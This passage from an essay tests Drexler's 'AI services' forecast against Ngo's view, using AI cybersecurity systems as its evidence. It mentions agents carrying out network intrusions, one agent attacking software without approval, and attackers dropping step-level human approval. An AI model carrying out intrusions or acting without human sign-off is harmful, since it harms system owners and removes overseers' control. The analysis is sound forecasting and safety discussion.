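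Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems. This is sensible, but it makes his forecast hard to test. If every system that received its task from a person counts as a service, services will come first almost by definition, because a person has to start the first agent. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* raised a similar worry in 2019, that a fuzzy idea of "service" had replaced a fuzzy idea of general AI.

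### Two comparisons in one

Comparing an early defensive system with a later hacking agent mixes the difference between defence and attack with the difference between bounded and open-ended systems. People who see AI bug-finding as support for Drexler usually make this comparison.

| | Bounded task | Closest to open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | DARPA's finalists repair a set of programs (August 2025) | Aardvark monitors a project continuously, and a person reviews its patches (October 2025) |
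| Attack | GPT-4 exploits a known flaw from its description (April 2024) | exploit_agent attacks newly patched software without approval (reported November 2026) |

The usual comparison is between the systems in the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table. These differ both in whether they attack or defend and in the type of system, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the result. The defensive systems also had the source code and a government sponsor, and their operators had no reason to hide.

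A fairer test of Drexler's claim compares systems within one row. In the attack row, the bounded system came first: GPT-4 could exploit known flaws nine months before models completed whole intrusions on test networks, even with help. This supports Drexler a little. However, the early bounded system was useful to attackers and came before Big Sleep's first discovery of an unknown flaw, so bounded systems can arrive first without giving defenders a lead.

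The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous, since it can mean working without help or choosing one's own goals. DARPA's finalist systems worked for almost six days with no human help, while GTG-1002's agents had to wait for approval at each main step. In 2025, the systems that needed less human help also had the more strictly defined task.

Even without these problems, an early defensive tool would be weak evidence for Drexler, because his critics expected one too. Suppose someone considers Drexler's and Ngo's views equally likely. Drexler's view gave a 90% chance that useful bounded tools for defence would appear early, and Ngo's gave an 80% chance. Seeing such tools should raise that person's confidence in Drexler's view from 50% to only about 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53). These percentages are invented, but the increase would be small for any two similar probabilities.

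The two views differ more about what happens later, when less limited systems work better and people must decide whether to keep the limits. The evidence is mixed. Some attackers have stopped approving individual steps, but Anthropic's repair product for companies still requires a person to accept every patch.

### How far software resembles other work

Programs provide fast, automatic checks that most other fields lack. Ngo's example of a possible service was an AI that learns from court documents to replace most lawyers. Such a service may take longer to become reliable, or its mistakes may take longer to find, because nobody can rerun a trial repeatedly to see which argument works.

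But the same features help agents. It is easy to check whether an agent has taken over a test network, and the agent can carry out the whole intrusion by typing commands. An agent that ran a factory would need machinery, suppliers and the legal authority to sign contracts. The features of software may therefore have sped up the arrival of both kinds of system, and it's hard to tell which gained more. The dates from cybersecurity are weak evidence of when either will arrive in law or manufacturing, or how far apart.

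The way Mythos Preview got its skills is more likely to carry over to other fields. A general model gained expert-level skill in a field its developer hadn't trained it for, and it learned the harmful uses along with the helpful ones. One example can't show how often this will happen. But where the same knowledge has both uses, as in much of chemistry, a developer may be unable to build the protective service without also building the dangerous one.
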